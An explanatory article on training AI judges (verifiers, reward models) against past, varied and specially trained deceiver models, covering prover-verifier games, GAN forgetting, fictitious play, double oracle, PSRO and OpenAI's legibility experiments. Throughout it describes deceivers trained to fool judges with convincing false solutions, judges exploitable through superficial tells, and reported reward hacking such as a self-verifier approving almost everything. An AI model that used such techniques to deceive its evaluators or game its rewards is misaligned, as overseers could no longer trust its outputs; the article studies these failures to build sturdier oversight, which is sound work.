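# Training AI judges against past, varied and specially trained adversaries

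## What goes wrong when a judge trains against a single adversary?

In machine learning, a judge is a model that decides whether another model's answer or argument is correct. Developers use judges to screen answers and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains other models to repeat highly scored behaviour more often. Depending on the field, a judge is also called a verifier, reward model or discriminator.

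A judge that is trained once and then fixed goes out of date because the model it judges keeps changing. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that when the verifier was frozen while the answering model kept learning, results on all five benchmarks were worse than with joint updates, and the verifier's error rate rose. Co-training addresses this by updating the judge and its adversary in turn or together. But if the judge trains against only one adversary, it can learn to recognise that adversary's habits while learning little about how to tell whether an answer is true.

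### One round of co-training

The set-up needs three models and ground-truth labels. An honest answerer earns reward for convincing the judge of correct answers, and a deceiver earns reward for getting the judge to accept something false. The judge learns from the labels, which mark answers "correct" or "incorrect". The set-up builds on *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), in which a verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and a prover earns reward for getting the verifier to say "yes", whether or not that is the right answer.

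*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a recent version that uses school mathematics problems with known answers. One round works as follows.

1. The deceiver writes false solutions. It sees the problem, another model's worked solution and the correct answer (which it needs in order to avoid it), and it writes a solution that ends in a different answer.
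2. The judge trains on these together with the honest answerer's solutions. For each one it outputs a probability that the solution is correct, and training moves that probability towards the label, 1 or 0.
3. The judge's weights now stay fixed while the deceiver trains. It writes four attempts at each problem, the judge scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. An attempt that reaches the correct answer draws a flat penalty, so the deceiver cannot earn reward by telling the truth.

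The judge then trains again on the new deceiver's output. Kim and Lee found that the deceiver needed more training steps in the second round than in the first to find convincing false solutions, and they take this as a sign that the judge had become more robust. It had become more robust against deceivers of that kind. But each round's deceiver started from the same base model and went through the same training, so a judge that had only learned this model's quirks could produce the same increase in training steps.

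### Why the judge's loss rewards a tell

The judge in such a game usually minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a solution with label $c$ (1 if correct, 0 if not) to which the judge gives probability $v$, the loss is

$$-\big[c \log v + (1-c)\log(1-v)\big].$$

The loss is small when the judge is confident and right, regardless of why it is right. The judge can therefore lower the loss by using any feature that predicts the label on the current training data. This includes a tell, which is a feature that gives away one deceiver's output but has no lasting connection with falsehood.

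A judge can score well by relying on a tell, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of the solutions are false, the deceiver opens 90% of its false solutions with the word "Clearly", and the honest answerer opens 5% of its correct ones that way. A judge that looks only at the first word, without checking any arithmetic, classifies 92.5% of solutions correctly. Its average loss is 0.26, compared with 0.69 for a judge that guesses.

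Now the deceiver trains against this judge and learns to write "Clearly" only 5% of the time. The judge accepts 95% of the false solutions, and its accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance. The deceiver only had to change how often it used one word. It can also move or hide an error in the working, but it can't remove every error, because a fully worked solution to a wrong answer must contain at least one.

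Judges pick up such cues even without a deceiver. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on reward models, lists response length, formatting, confidence markers and template-like phrases among the superficial features that these models come to favour over real quality. Training against a single deceiver plausibly makes the problem worse, because all of its false answers come from one set of weights and are likely to share a style.

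### Forgetting and cycling

A judge can learn a tell within a single round, but two other failures, forgetting and cycling, take several. Once the deceiver stops using "Clearly", the word predicts nothing in the new training data, and updates that teach the judge a newer tell can overwrite what it learned about the old one. If the deceiver then drifts back to "Clearly" and it works again, the two models are cycling, and both keep changing without the judge getting any better. These failures need different fixes from learning a tell. A judge that perfectly remembered a hundred tells would not cycle through them, but it might still fail to catch a new one.

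Generative adversarial networks (GANs), a design for producing images that dates from 2014, offer a well-studied case of both forgetting and cycling. A GAN pairs a generator, which turns random noise into images, with a discriminator, which receives both real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. The discriminator $D$ and generator $G$ pull one quantity in opposite directions:

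$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

where $x$ is a real image and $z$ is noise. The discriminator corresponds to the judge and the generator to the deceiver, with "real" in place of "true". The two usually update in alternation, and the discriminator normally sees fakes from the current generator only.

Two studies from 2018 independently found that discriminators forget what they learned earlier. In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) trained small networks on points drawn from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The discriminator at training step 3,500 classified fakes from step 3,000 as real, and the generator's output kept moving around the circle indefinitely. On handwritten digits, they tracked the discriminator's scores for a fixed set of old fakes from step 10,000 to step 200,000 and found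 that the scores fluctuated randomly.

Thanh-Tung and Tran's simplest example has one real data point at zero on a line and one fake point to its right. They prove that, for a small discriminator trained on just these two points, the best scoring function keeps rising from right to left along the whole line. The generator follows the slope and moves the fake left, past the real point. The discriminator then tilts the other way, and the fake moves back. If the training data also includes one old fake on the opposite side from the current one, the discriminator has to score both sides low. Its peak then settles on the real point, and the fake converges there.

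They give two causes of forgetting. The discriminator's updates use no information from earlier generators, and the features that separate current fakes from real data may not separate earlier fakes from it. The second cause arises when the discriminator relies on tells, which give away only particular fakes. If it had learned something lasting about the real data, it could keep using that against every new set of fakes and would have much less to overwrite.

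In *Generative Adversarial Network Training Is a Continual Learning Problem*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) measured forgetting more directly. They saved sets of 70,000 fake digits at intervals during one GAN's training, then trained a fresh discriminator on each set in turn without returning to earlier ones. Each time it moved to a new set, its accuracy on the previous one dropped steeply. Penalizing changes to the weights that had mattered for earlier sets reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. The procedure probably overstates forgetting in normal GAN training, which does not train the discriminator to convergence on every set as this experiment did.

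The same memory penalty also improved the generators. On the eight clusters, a rough score of sample quality and diversity rose from 2.8 to 7.7, compared with about 7.9 for real data. The gains on natural images were smaller. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Liang and colleagues used a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, which fell from 41.4 to 34.8 with a plain network. With a network whose discriminator already had a stabilising constraint, it fell only from 27.2 to 25.5, so forgetting was evidently one of several problems.

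These earlier results apply to judges of truth only by analogy. The networks were small and mostly started from random weights, whereas a language-model judge starts with much general knowledge, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The goal also differs. GAN training has a natural end point, at which the generator is perfect. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018) points out that the best discriminator then outputs 0.5 for everything and doesn't need to retain anything. A judge still needs to retain what it has learned, because a false answer stays false however well the deceiver writes it.

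### How to read specialisation off a cross-play table

Specialisation is the gap between a judge's accuracy on the adversaries it trained against and its accuracy on adversaries held out from training. A cross-play table shows this gap by testing every judge against every adversary. The table below uses invented numbers. Deceivers 1, 2 and 3 come from three successive rounds of co-training. The first three rows show one judge, saved after each round, and the last row shows a different judge that trained against all three deceivers together. No judge trained against the outside deceiver. Each cell gives the judge's accuracy in per cent on an even mix of true answers and that deceiver's false ones, so 50 is chance.

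| Judge | Deceiver 1 | Deceiver 2 | Deceiver 3 | Outside deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 95 | 58 | 61 | 57 |
| After round 2 | 66 | 94 | 55 | 60 |
| After round 3 | 54 | 71 | 96 | 59 |
| Trained on all three | 90 | 89 | 91 | 68 |

The judge's accuracy against deceiver 1 falls from 95 to 66 to 54 as it trains against later deceivers. A developer who watches only the current pairing would miss this forgetting, because those scores are 95, 94 and 96. Forgetting also makes cycling possible, since a third-round deceiver that revived the first one's trick would now succeed nearly every time. The judge has also specialised. After round 3 it scores 96 against its latest opponent but 59 against the outsider, a gap of 37 points. Training on all three deceivers fixes the forgetting and lowers accuracy against each by only a few points, but it still leaves a gap of 22 points. That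 judge's scores of around 90 mostly reflect its memory of the deceivers it trained on, and only the outside column tests whether it has learned anything more general.

Researchers have made tables like this for detectors of generated images, and a small one exists for text. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) trained discriminators to tell human-written summaries from a model's. They varied only the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's word choices are. A discriminator trained on summaries generated with no randomness gave such summaries an average 17% probability of being human. It gave 84% to summaries sampled from the same model at the ordinary temperature, more than the 79% it gave to human writing. Training on three temperatures together lowered the score for both kinds of machine text to 24%, but it also lowered the score for human writing to 69%. Changing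 one sampling setting was enough to fool the first discriminator, and a deceiver with different weights is likely to be at least as hard a test.

Game-playing programs also specialise. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another in shared memory. Together, the programs evolved against a single opponent could defeat or match 283 of 294 human-written rivals, but each one alone defeated only about 28%.

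Pooled accuracy can hide the direction of a judge's errors, so it helps to record separately how often the judge rejects true answers. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) examines lie detectors that read a language model's internal activations. When a detector's training data differed from the data it was used on, false alarms on truthful answers could rise to impractical levels. A judge that rejects so many true answers is of little use, even if it also stops many lies.

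### Remedies, and an error they can miss

Three remedies change what the judge trains against. A historical mixture combines the current deceiver's answers with those of saved earlier checkpoints, so old tricks stay in the training data. Kim and Lee already use one in which each round counts twice as much as the one before. Fictitious play, a procedure from game theory, is a precursor of this idea. With a population, one judge trains against several separately trained deceivers, so one deceiver's quirks predict the label less well. An exploiter is an agent trained only to beat a particular judge, and the weaknesses it finds become new training material.

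Variety among opponents does not help if the judge and the model it scores come to share a mistake. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed reward signals, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that an evaluator and a policy (the model in training) can collapse into "shared shortcuts" if they adapt closely to each other without outside grounding. They recommend anchoring the training loop with outside human preference data, or making the evaluator compete against the policy's specific exploits. They offer this as part of a general hypothesis about reward hacking, and their evidence comes from other people's experiments.

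Other work from 2026 gives this warning some support. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model both wrote answers and verified them, and the verifier gradually came to approve almost everything. This raised the reward without improving the answers, and the score on an instruction-following test fell by roughly 19 points over 400 training steps. *$V_1$* (2026) reports that if the verifier trains on pairs of wrong solutions, the generator may start to produce empty ones, which are very easy to judge correctly. Both cases involve training writing and verifying together, with rewards for agreement. A game with opposed rewards should be less prone to these failures, because a deceiver gains nothing by making the judge's work easy.

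Ground-truth labels also protect the judge, but only against errors that change the label. Kim and Lee label solutions by comparing final answers, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct. The judge learns to accept such solutions, the honest answerer earns reward for writing them, and a cross-play table scored with the same labels would show the judge's verdicts on them as accurate in every column.

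## Why should facing past or varied adversaries help, in theory?

Adding past or varied adversaries changes the training data, which partly determines whether a judge learns a tell or something more general. Suppose lies come in two styles. The current deceiver uses style A, and an earlier one used style B. Training can produce either a specialist, which catches every lie in style A and none in style B, or a generalist, which catches 90% of the lies in each style. Both judges accept every true answer.

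If all the lies in the training data are in style A, the specialist catches 100% of them and the generalist 90%, so training selects the specialist. If a share $b$ of the lies are in style B, the specialist catches $1-b$ of the total and the generalist still catches 90%. Training therefore selects the generalist once more than 10% of the lies are in style B. This threshold equals the generalist's miss rate, so a weaker generalist is selected only if the mix contains more old lies. One that caught 60% of each style would be selected only if B made up more than 40% of the lies.

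Suppose also that neither judge catches any lies in a third style, C, which no deceiver has used yet. Adding more examples of A and B does not help with C, because past play contains no examples of it. A real generalist might do better if catching both A and B forces it to check the answer itself, but the mixture does not guarantee this.

### Fictitious play

The example fixes the mix of styles in advance. In co-training, the deceiver chooses the style and switches to whichever one the judge misses. If each side responds only to the other's latest version, the deceiver cycles between A and B, the judge cycles between specialising in A and specialising in B, and training never selects the generalist.

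Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, makes each player respond to the opponent's whole history. It is a procedure for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let $M_{ij}$ be the share of lies in style $j$ that judge $i$ catches, and let $x_t$ and $y_t$ count how often the judge and the deceiver have used each of their strategies after $t$ rounds. In the next round they choose

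$$i_t \in \arg\max_i\,(M y_t)_i, \qquad j_t \in \arg\min_j\,(M^\top x_t)_j,$$

and add these choices to the counts. In training terms, each new judge trains to convergence on an equal mix of every past deceiver's lies, and each new deceiver trains against an equal mix of every past judge. A historical mixture for the judge is only half of this. In Kim and Lee's set-up, for instance, the deceiver trains against the current judge alone.

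The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies at which neither player can gain by changing alone. These strategies are often random mixtures. For a judge mixture $p$ and a deceiver mixture $q$, the distance from equilibrium is the duality gap,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(p,q) = \max_i\,(Mq)_i - \min_j\,(M^\top p)_j .$$

The gap is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. A player's exploitability is how much it can lose to an opponent that plays the best response to it. The gap is zero exactly when the players are at equilibrium. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that in every finite zero-sum game the players' average strategies get arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria, from any starting point and under any rule for breaking ties.

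Robinson's theorem covers the players' average strategies but not their latest ones. Suppose the example also has a B specialist, play starts with style A against the A specialist, and ties go to the generalist and to style A. The deceiver uses A in round 1, B in rounds 2 to 13, A in rounds 14 to 123 and B in rounds 124 to 1,113. The judge is the generalist in all but 10 of those rounds. Its average play catches 89.6% of lies in either style, and no judge can guarantee more than 90%. But the judge becomes a B specialist in round 1,112, so it catches no lies when the deceiver returns to A in round 1,114. A developer who stopped there and deployed the newest judge would get almost no benefit from a thousand rounds of history. The theorem instead supports keeping all the judges and drawing one at random for each answer.

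The deceiver's average never settles in this example. It swings between about 90% B and about 90% A, and each swing takes about ten times as long as the one before. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that in some games no tie-breaking rule can make the average settle. These include games like this one, where a player has a range of equilibrium strategies, all of them mixtures. Any mix of 10% to 90% B is an equilibrium strategy for the deceiver here, so the swings do the judge little harm.

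In rock-paper-scissors, the averages settle but the latest strategies keep cycling. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the pattern: one round of the first action, three of the second, five of the third, seven of the first, and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last. After 900 rounds the counts are 280, 300 and 320, close to the equilibrium of one third each, but each player is still repeating a single action for dozens of rounds at a time.

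### How many rounds it takes

A guarantee of eventual convergence is of little use if convergence takes too many rounds. A bound from 1958 shows that the gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ when the players have $m$ and $n$ strategies. With ten strategies each, that bound allows a tenfold reduction in the gap to take $10^{18}$ times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a much faster rate of $t^{-1/2}$, at which a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many rounds. The gap does shrink at this rate in rock-paper-scissors.

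Karlin's conjecture is false in general. Daskalakis and Pan found the first counterexample in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but it needs an adversary who breaks every tie in the least helpful way. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) then supported a weaker version of the conjecture by proving Karlin's rate for one family of games when the tie-breaking rule is fixed in advance. Wang disproved the weaker version too, using a game with ten actions per player where no ties occur after the first round and the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$.

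Most recently, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed, for every whole number $k \geq 2$, a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$, and verified the construction in the proof checker Lean. No single negative power of $t$ therefore bounds the gap in all games. In the game with 20 actions per player, the rate is $t^{-1/4}$, so reducing the gap tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Researchers do not yet know which properties of a game ensure Karlin's rate, or how slow the worst case can get for a given number of actions.

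These games are specially built, and co-training a judge may be much easier. But each round of co-training is a full training run for both models, and a developer will do perhaps five or ten. None of the rates guarantees much over so few rounds, so the theory is better read as a reason to expect improvement than as an estimate of its size.

Fictitious play is slow partly because it counts every past round equally. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that it is a version of Frank-Wolfe, a standard optimisation method, with a step size of $1/(t+1)$, so each new response moves the average less than the one before. A mixture that favours recent rounds can move faster, but it retains less of the older ones. Under Kim and Lee's weighting, in which each round counts twice as much as the previous one, four rounds of only style A would reduce style B to less than 7% of the lies, and the specialist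 in the two-style example would win again.

### Double oracle

A developer could work out which past strategies still matter instead of weighting them all equally. The double oracle algorithm, introduced by McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, does this. Each player starts with a pool of one strategy. In every iteration, the algorithm solves the game restricted to these pools, which gives an equilibrium mixture for each player. It then searches the full game for each player's best response to the other's mixture and adds it to that player's pool. When neither search finds a new strategy, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game.

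In the two-style example, this takes four iterations. The algorithm starts with style A and the A specialist, adds style B, then adds the B specialist. The equilibrium of the small game is then an even mix of A and B. Each specialist catches half of this mix and the generalist catches 90%, so the next search adds the generalist. The fourth iteration finds nothing to add.

McMahan and colleagues applied the algorithm to a robot that crosses a building while an opponent places sensors to detect it. The algorithm finished in 14 to 47 iterations. On one map with 92 possible sensor placements, it took 18 seconds, compared with 8,713 seconds for solving the whole game directly. This speed isn't guaranteed, because in the worst case the algorithm has to add every strategy in the game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

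In the robot problem, both sides could also compute exact best responses. A shortest-path algorithm found the robot's best route, and the opponent could check every placement. No such search exists for a deceiver that writes text. Reinforcement learning finds some good lies but may miss much better ones, and then the algorithm stops too early.

*Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) splits the resulting error, a strategy pair's exploitability in the full game, into two parts. The first is the pair's exploitability within the discovered strategies. The second is the discovery gap, which is how much more the players could gain from strategies nobody has found. In the two-style example, the generalist misses 10% of lies in the styles on record and 100% of lies in style C. If C exists and the search missed it, the discovery gap is 90 percentage points, even though the game among known strategies looks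 solved. Measuring the gap requires a new search against the final judge, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how good that search is.

### Overfitting to a training partner

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) replace the exact search with reinforcement learning. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for games too large to solve directly. A policy here is a trained agent. Each round has three steps.

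1. The saved policies play one another, and the results go into a payoff table.
2. A solver uses the table to assign each saved policy a probability.
3. Each player trains a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities, then adds it to the pool.

The probabilities determine which older method this reproduces. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives the circular process from the start of this section. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Later systems choose weights in other ways, such as favouring opponents an agent still loses to.

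Lanctot and colleagues point out that an equilibrium can give some saved policies no weight, and that a new policy trained against it may then do badly in situations that only those policies create. They therefore give every saved policy a minimum probability. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), in which a language model writes game-playing programs, suggests a similar problem, because the equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the latest counter-policy and a response to that equilibrium can be brittle against the rest of the pool. In judge training, the problem would be that an old deceiver is dropped because the current judge already catches it, and the judge then forgets how to catch it.

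The same paper by Lanctot and colleagues has a test for overfitting to a training partner, which they call joint-policy correlation. They ran the same training several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run and recorded the reward for each pair, which gives a kind of cross-play table. With $\bar D$ as the average reward for partners that trained together and $\bar O$ as the average for partners from different runs, the proportional loss is

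$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

The table below gives the loss for agents that trained only with each other and for agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO that had ten levels of saved policies. In laser tag, agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam.

| Game and map | Trained only with each other | Parallel PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
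| Laser tag, small3 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering apples | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Finding a path | 2.2% | none |

On the worst map, an agent lost almost three quarters of its reward when paired with one from a separate but otherwise identical training run. Training against varied opponents removed most of that loss, but on two of the three maps it also reduced an agent's reward with its own partner by about 7%. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the small4 map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. In the other two games, agents showed almost no overfitting even without varied opponents, presumably because they did not need to coordinate.

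Lanctot and colleagues added both players' rewards together, so the loss partly reflects poor coordination and does not directly show how easily an adversary could beat either player. The strangers were also very similar to the partners, since only the random seed differed. The equivalent test for a judge would use a deceiver from a rerun of the same training. This is easier than facing a deceiver built on another model, but it takes few resources, and a judge that fails it has clearly specialised to its training opponent.

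Their experiments with a small version of poker show that one agent can do better than another against known opponents and still be more exploitable. PSRO and its parallel version scored higher against a set of fixed opponents than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but the fictitious-play agents eventually became less exploitable. Similarly, a judge could be accurate against saved deceivers and still be exploitable by new ones.

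### When the newest judge is good enough

Keeping every past judge and drawing one at random is awkward, and developers would rather deploy a single model. Ge, Xia and colleagues (2018) proved in *Fictitious GAN* that relying on a single model can be safe for a GAN's discriminator. In their method, each new discriminator trains against an equal mix of saved generators, and each new generator trains against an equal mix of saved discriminators.

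In one example where ordinary training fails, the data are zeros and ones, with ones making up 25%. If each network makes its best response to the other's latest version, the generator produces only ones, then only zeros, then only ones again. Under fictitious play, the individual generators still keep changing what they produce, but their average output converges to the right proportion.

The general theorem has two parts. If both networks reach their exact best responses every time, the average of the generators' output distributions converges to the distribution of the real data, and the latest discriminator converges to an output of 0.5 everywhere. The generators need averaging and the discriminator does not, because its best response to a mixture of generators is the single function

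$$D_n(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + \bar p_n(x)},$$

where $\bar p_n$ is the average distribution of all the generators so far. As this average settles, so does the discriminator. The judge in the two-style example had to jump between three fixed options, whereas a discriminator with enough capacity can adjust smoothly.

For a judge of truth, the right verdict on an answer stays the same from round to round, so a sufficiently capable judge can be right about the answers of both old and new deceivers. But a judge with that much capacity can also fit every answer in its history and still be wrong about other answers, and the theorem doesn't rule out those errors. If a network is too small to represent a generalist, the best it can do in the two-style example is to switch at random between the two specialists, which catches only half the lies.

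Ge and colleagues' experiments support the method only weakly. When the data were points from eight clusters, the generator covered all eight. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they saved only five past models because of memory limits. They measured image quality with the Inception score, where higher is better. The score rose from 6.16 to 6.63 for a standard network and from 7.16 to 7.27 for one that also used image labels, though the error margins for the second result overlap. They also report 6.72 for their own reproduction of the standard network, which beats 6.63, so the larger gain may come from comparing with a weak published baseline. Scores did tend to rise with the number of saved models. None of these results shows whether the discriminators became better at recognising old or unfamiliar fakes, because they all measure the generators.

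### An honest answerer changes the game

Everything so far assumes a zero-sum game. A judge and a deceiver come close to one, because the deceiver gains when the judge accepts a lie. But the game is not zero-sum once an honest answerer takes part, because the judge and the honest answerer both gain when the judge accepts a correct answer.

Robinson's theorem covers only zero-sum games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described games with three strategies per player in which fictitious play never reaches the equilibrium. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) found that fictitious play could converge in one such game when it started from random mixed strategies, but it did so only about a third of the time. Fictitious play also converges in some other classes of games, including those where all players have identical interests. A judge facing an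 honest answerer and a deceiver shares interests with the first and is opposed to the second, and none of these results covers that combination.

An equilibrium of such a game can also be useless. Suppose the judge ignores the solutions and the honest answerer writes uninformative ones. The judge gains nothing by starting to read them, and the answerer gains nothing by writing better ones for a judge that does not read. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* calls this the coordination problem and examines eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the question. If the judge sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can adopt whichever rule is right for that question, "always answer yes" or "always answer no", and it does not learn to check solutions. If the answerer commits first, its best option is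 to reveal nothing about the true answer, since the judge would use any information against it. Only the two versions in which the judge commits first, before seeing the question, have no bad equilibria.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, knowing that a follower will then make its best response. A judge that leads can commit to accepting only solutions it can check, which gives the honest answerer a reason to write them. The same commitment exposes the judge to the best lie available, so it has to choose a rule that rejects that lie.

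In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for a judge that scores written solutions between 0 and 1. They defined two properties.

- Completeness: for every problem, the honest answerer's solution is correct and the judge gives it a score of 1.
- Soundness: the judge gives a score of 0 to every incorrect solution that any answerer from the same model family can produce.

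The theorem assumes that an answerer always earns more for fulfilling its role (being correct if honest, incorrect if deceptive) than for failing to, and that among solutions that fulfil the role, those the judge scores higher earn more. Under these assumptions, the judge and answerers are complete and sound if and only if they form a Stackelberg equilibrium with the judge as leader. The earlier paper argues that a judge that still accepted some lie or rejected the honest answerer's correct solutions could do strictly better by committing to a complete and sound rule, so it would not yet be at an equilibrium.

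The theorem requires that the answerers can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. This is unrealistic, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge, because language models produce varying output and can represent only some of the possible mappings. The limited range of mappings matters particularly for soundness, because a judge can be perfectly sound against a model family that never produces lies in style C and still accept every such lie from another family.

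Training is also not guaranteed to find the equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the judge, as leader, anticipates how the next deceiver will respond to it. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues train the judge on a mixture of answerers from earlier rounds, then train new answerers against it, and hope to reach an approximate local equilibrium. Learning from the attacks that worked on earlier judges substitutes for anticipating the next deceiver's response.

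### More diversity need not mean less exploitability

If past adversaries leave gaps, one remedy is to reward new adversaries for being different from them. Whether this helps depends on how difference is measured. Many variants of PSRO measure it by payoffs. Each policy gets a row of results against the saved opponents, and a new policy counts as diverse if its row lies outside the range that mixtures of existing rows can cover. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that enlarging this range is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering exploitability.

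Measuring diversity by payoffs can misjudge how useful a deceiver is for training, as two hypothetical examples show. The first deceiver writes lies so clumsy that every saved judge catches them. Its row of zeros may be new to the payoff table, so it looks diverse, but training on it teaches a judge almost nothing. Yao and colleagues warn about agents like this, which lose on purpose to get unusual payoffs. The second deceiver fools every saved judge, as an existing one does, but with a different trick. Its row is identical to the existing one, so it adds no diversity by this measure, even though a judge needs to learn both tricks.

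Yao and colleagues propose measuring the policies themselves. The policy hull is the set of all strategies that a player can form by mixing its saved policies. Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that the players can achieve using only mixtures from their pools. If one pair of hulls contains another, its population exploitability is never higher, and it reaches zero exactly when the hulls contain an equilibrium of the full game. Their method therefore rewards a new policy both for beating the current opponents and for its distance from the existing hull:

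$$\pi^{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{u(\pi,\sigma) + \lambda \min_{\pi' \in \mathcal H}\mathrm{dist}(\pi,\pi')\Big\}.$$

Here $u$ is the payoff against the opponent's equilibrium mixture $\sigma$, $\mathcal H$ is the hull, and $\lambda$ is the weight on distance. The distance is the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities in the situations that arise during play.

In the card game Goofspiel, agents trained this way won 58% to 64% of games against agents from three other versions of PSRO. They were also less exploitable in the small poker game and in a table of results between 888 StarCraft agents. The best value of $\lambda$ varied between games, and Yao and colleagues give no rule for choosing it. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) also favours comparing behaviour over comparing payoffs, for the same reason.

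The approach may work poorly for deceivers that write text. A language model's actions are words, so two deceivers that make the same error in different words would be far apart by this measure. Rewarding that distance could fill a population with paraphrases. The theorem would still hold, since a larger hull never raises population exploitability, but it does not guarantee that adding a particular deceiver lowers exploitability by a useful amount. A measure better suited to judges would compare the errors that deceivers make and how they hide them, which requires a way to recognise those errors.

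## Do verifiers and debate judges become harder to fool when their opponents vary?

Few experiments have tested the theory by training a language-model judge against changing opponents and then attacking it. The most thorough is still Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 experiment, in which most of the judges became harder to fool from round to round. But neither this experiment nor the later ones below compare a judge trained against varied opponents with an otherwise identical judge trained against one, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from variety.

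### A judge that restarts every round

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems, which current models solve easily. They added 100,000 synthetic examples to the problem set, then split it in half so that the judge and the answerers never trained on the same problem. One model played both the honest answerer and the deceiver, depending on its prompt.

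Each round has two phases.

1. The judge starts from the same initial weights as in every other round. It trains on solutions from the base model, which is the answerer before any training in the game, and from the answerers of all earlier rounds. Each of these sources supplies equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The judge's weights stay fixed while the answerer, which also restarts from its initial weights, trains by reinforcement learning in both roles.

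In round 0, the judge trains only on the base model's solutions. In later rounds, solutions from newer answerers replace some of these, and every earlier round gets an equal share. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of training stay the same, so later judges don't get more data. Only the data carries over between rounds, not what earlier judges learned. If a developer using this design dropped an old deceiver from the mixture, the next judge would therefore have no training on that deceiver's solutions.

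The judge learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. For a correct solution $z^+$ and an incorrect one $z^-$, the main part of its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(V(x,z^+) - V(x,z^-)\big),$$

where $V$ is the judge's score, $x$ is the problem and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. A small extra term keeps the scores centred near zero. In preliminary tests, cross-entropy loss led to much the same training dynamics. This loss rewards tells just as cross-entropy does.

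The answerer's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for other attempts at the same problem. A below-average solution gets −1, whether or not it is correct. An above-average solution gets its margin over the average if it fits the answerer's role (correct for the honest answerer, incorrect for the deceiver) and the negative of that margin if it does not. The deceiver therefore has to learn to write incorrect solutions that are still convincing.

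### How well the judges resisted attack

During training, the deceiver needed more steps in each round to find false solutions that scored as well as the honest answerer's correct ones. This could have been a side effect of the two roles sharing one set of weights. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate deceivers against the saved judges, using three different rewards:

- the same reward as in training;
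- a stricter reward, which pays the judge's score for a false solution and a constant penalty for a correct one;
- the judge's score alone, regardless of whether the solution is correct.

The first two attacks succeed when 95% of the deceiver's solutions are wrong and its wrong solutions score as high as the honest answerer's correct ones. The third succeeds when the attacker's accuracy falls below 20%.

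Over five rounds, all three attacks tended to need more steps. The results depended heavily on the judge's size, which the table gives as pretraining compute relative to the answerer's.

| Judge's relative size | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training became unstable and produced weak answerers |
| 1/1,000 | The same-reward and score-only attacks kept succeeding until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after round 0 |
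| Equal | The judge did not become more robust in later rounds |

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest judge was unable to check the solutions, and that a judge as large as the answerer had trouble because a deceiver that closely resembles its judge can more easily anticipate the judge's mistakes. They could not rule out badly chosen training settings in either case. If their explanation is right, though, developers who use a model to judge copies of itself should expect little from repeated rounds.

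The 1/100 judge already resisted every attack in round 1, when its data came from the base model and only one generation of trained answerers, so an accumulation of past deceivers cannot explain that resistance. Older deceivers might still have helped in later rounds, but the attacks stopped at 8,000 steps and could not measure improvement beyond that point.

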